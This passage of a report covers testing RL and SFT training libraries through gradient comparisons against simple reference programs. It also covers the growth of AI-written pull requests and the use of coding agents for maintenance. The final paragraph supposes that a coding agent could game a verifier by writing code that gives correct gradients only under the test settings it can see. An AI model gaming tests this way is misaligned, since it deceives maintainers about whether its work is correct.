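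Developers of reinforcement learning libraries also run larger tests, but many of these only confirm that training works at all. VeRL-Omni, a sister project of verl for models that handle images and sound, has four planned layers of tests, described in its *CI/CD Layers* (2026). The first checks individual functions without a GPU. The second runs short training jobs with tiny models and passes if they don't crash. The full set of these jobs needs eight GPUs. The third trains for 20 steps every night and compares the results with those of a stored earlier run, but it covers only one training recipe, and a failure doesn't block a change. The fourth, which would train real models on real data before a release, did not exist yet in August 2026.

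NVIDIA tests NeMo RL in similar layers and has a tool that searches the project's history for the change that broke a test. The tool tests the middle of the remaining range each time, so it can find one bad change among 1,000 in about ten runs. It works only if the fault makes a test fail. An example in NVIDIA's *Test NeMo RL* passes an SFT run if the loss at step nine is below 1,500, and the run shown had a loss of 817. That limit would catch a run that had gone badly wrong but miss a fault that changed the loss by a tenth.

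### A comparison test that fits on two GPUs

A more informative check compares a library's gradient with one from a program simple enough to trust. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's distributed trainer. The tool trains a small model for one step with Megatron-LM and one step on a single GPU, then compares the intermediate results of every part of the network. It found 11 known bugs and three new ones. One made the model look up the wrong entries for some words when several GPUs shared the vocabulary. With this bug, the loss in an ordinary training run took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct loss by 3%.

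Rounding errors grow as a calculation passes through the network, so it is hard to decide how large a difference has to be before it counts as a bug. Jiang and colleagues run the trusted program twice, the second time with its input changed by about the smallest amount the number format can represent. The differences between the two runs show how much disagreement rounding alone can cause in each part of the network.

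DeepSpeed's developers used a simpler comparison to confirm one of their 2026 repairs. They trained a model of about 64 million parameters for ten steps on two GPUs, with 64 examples per update. They changed only how they split the examples, which should have left the final losses almost the same.

| DeepSpeed version | Loss with 2 examples per GPU at a time | Loss with 8 examples per GPU at a time | Difference |
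|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 6.896 | 6.999 | 0.103 |
| Repaired | 6.9057 | 6.9059 | 0.0002 |

The faulty version's difference was about 500 times as large as the repaired version's. A developer could combine the two methods to check a library's SFT code:

1. Choose a model of about 60 million parameters. Turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and save the starting parameters.
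2. Choose 640 examples with answers from a few tokens to several hundred tokens long. Fix their order so that each of ten updates always uses the same 64.
3. Write a plain PyTorch program for one GPU. For each update, it should add up the losses of all the answer tokens in the 64 examples, divide by the number of those tokens and compute the gradient.
4. Run the same ten updates in the library on two GPUs, first with two examples per GPU and 16 micro-batches, then with eight per GPU and four micro-batches. Turn on the features to be tested, such as offloading.
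5. For each block of parameters, divide the size of the difference between the library's first gradient and the plain program's by the size of the latter. Compare the result with the rounding differences that Jiang and colleagues' method gives.
6. Compare the losses over all ten updates, in case a fault appears only after the first.

The fifth step matters because the library computes the first loss before it changes any parameters, so that loss can be right even if the gradient is wrong. Later gradients are harder to compare because small differences build up. In the repaired version, the two gradient norms agreed to within 0.01% at the first step but differed by 6% at the fifth, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*.

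Running one test on two GPUs for ten minutes, at $3 an hour each, would cost $1, and most of that time would go to starting the programs. Testing three ZeRO stages, with and without offloading, in two number formats and for four training methods would take 48 tests. Running all of them every week would cost about $2,500 a year. The larger cost is paying an engineer who understands each method well enough to write the plain version and can tell a real fault from a false alarm.

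Developers don't always write such tests even when they know they need them. In April 2025 a verl developer requested one to check whether the loss stays the same with and without gradient accumulation. The request, *Tests for gradient accumulation* (2025), was still open in mid-2026, with no comments and no assignee, although the project was very active. A test like this for verl's SFT code could have exposed the averaging error that the developers corrected seven months after the request. DeepSpeed's fix also came without a permanent test, though its description includes a script that could become one.

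### Which faults each check would catch

| Fault | One step against a plain program | Same run in a second library | Warning built into the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed's dropped gradients | Yes, with offloading and at least three micro-batches | Yes | Unlikely |
| Loss averaged by micro-batch | Yes, if answers differ in length | Only if the second library is correct | No |
| Swapped weights in TRL's distillation | Yes, unless β is 0.5 | Yes, if it has its own code | No |
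| Wrong gradient of GRPO's penalty | Only if the plain program uses the exact KL divergence | Not if both follow the published formula | No |
| Different probabilities in trainer and engine | Only if the test includes the engine | Possibly | Probably, because of the clipping |
| Stories cut short by a study's own code | No | Not if both get the shortened text | No |

A plain program would catch most of the coding errors, but it can't show that the method is right. If it copies GRPO's penalty from the original paper, the plain program and the library will compute the same wrong gradient. A test on two GPUs can also miss a fault that appears only when hundreds of GPUs share a model.

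Running a whole experiment in a second library tests more of the software at once, including parts that nobody thought to check. Limozin and colleagues found the offloading fault this way. But the results are noisy. The gain from correcting the averaging error alone was no larger than the variation between runs, so they would have needed roughly nine runs of each version for the gain to be twice its standard error. Comparing gradients could show the same error in one step.

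Some developers publish results that others can try to reproduce. NVIDIA released the measurements from its own runs along with version 0.5.0 of NeMo RL in January 2026. Repeating such runs at each release would reveal faults introduced since the last one, but not older faults, because those would have affected the earlier results too.

Warnings run on every user's settings, including combinations that the maintainers never test. Hugging Face wants TRL's planned warnings to suggest a remedy that a beginner or a coding agent can act on. But the suggested remedy can be wrong even when the problem is real. One of Hugging Face's example warnings suggests lowering the learning rate if too many updates leave the clipping range. Phantom clipping could also trigger that warning, yet in the experiments on TRL, a higher learning rate allowed the failing run to learn.

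### More contributions than people can review

Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) counted about 44 AI-written pull requests a month to Transformers in the third quarter of 2025 and 167 in April 2026. After someone asked for one routine change across many files, 39 people submitted nearly identical pull requests, each for a different model. A maintainer reviewing them one by one would have had to make the same judgment 39 times.

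PyTorch has the same problem. Its triage group, which assigns incoming pull requests to reviewers, found that both regular and new contributors were submitting more, but that merges had not kept pace. PyTorch's *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) suggests this was because many of the proposals were poor and review capacity was already the limit. Good contributions can get stuck as well. Thread titles on PyTorch's developer forum from July to October 2026 include complaints about pull requests that had waited a month or two and about reviewers who didn't respond.

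Projects have responded with stricter rules. Contributors to vLLM who use AI must first check for duplicate work, and the project warns that breaking its rules can lead to an automatic ban. Hugging Face tells contributors to Transformers that maintainers may close some pull requests without reviewing them. Other projects refuse all outside contributions, according to the PyTorch developer Edward Yang (ezyang, 2026). Refusing them would be a loss for training libraries, because outsiders found several of the faults described earlier, including the swapped weights in TRL and the silent scoring failure in verl.

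### What AI can take over

The machine-written proposals can also help locate faults. Of 772 that Hugging Face classified, 39% were meant to fix defects, and these clustered in a few areas, such as loading models and converting text into tokens. Even if most of the fixes are wrong, many attempts to repair the same code suggest a fault there.

Hugging Face also had agents merge hundreds of the proposals into a separate copy of Transformers. The agents combined duplicates, dropped outdated changes and undid at least one merge that failed its checks. Three small models then scored exactly the same on three benchmarks as they had with the original software. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes were safe. Two of the nine original scores were zero, so they couldn't fall, and all nine were multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each test had only about 20 questions. The benchmarks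 also tested only question answering, not training, so a wrong gradient would not have affected the scores.

Professional developers already use agents for upkeep. The DeepSpeed change by Lian and Ruwase lists the coding agent Cursor as a co-author. In its guidelines for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) encourages developers to have agents fix many small bugs that would never justify days of a person's time, provided the team agrees the fixes are worth reviewing. A human must still read every line of ordinary changes. PyTorch also plans an automatic reviewer that checks each change against a list of things people forget to check when they are tired, such as a new public function or an unnecessary transfer of data from the GPU. A second planned tool would approve low-risk changes automatically, but only for maintainers who may already approve changes to those files.

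PyTorch doesn't accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main repository, but it would consider accepting such code if a human had reviewed a program that verifies its results. In a training library, the plain program in the comparison test could be that verifier. A maintainer could carefully review a page of straightforward mathematics and let an agent rewrite the much longer, faster version. The maintainer would have to hide some of the test settings from the agent, because otherwise the agent might write code that gives the right gradient only under the settings it can see.
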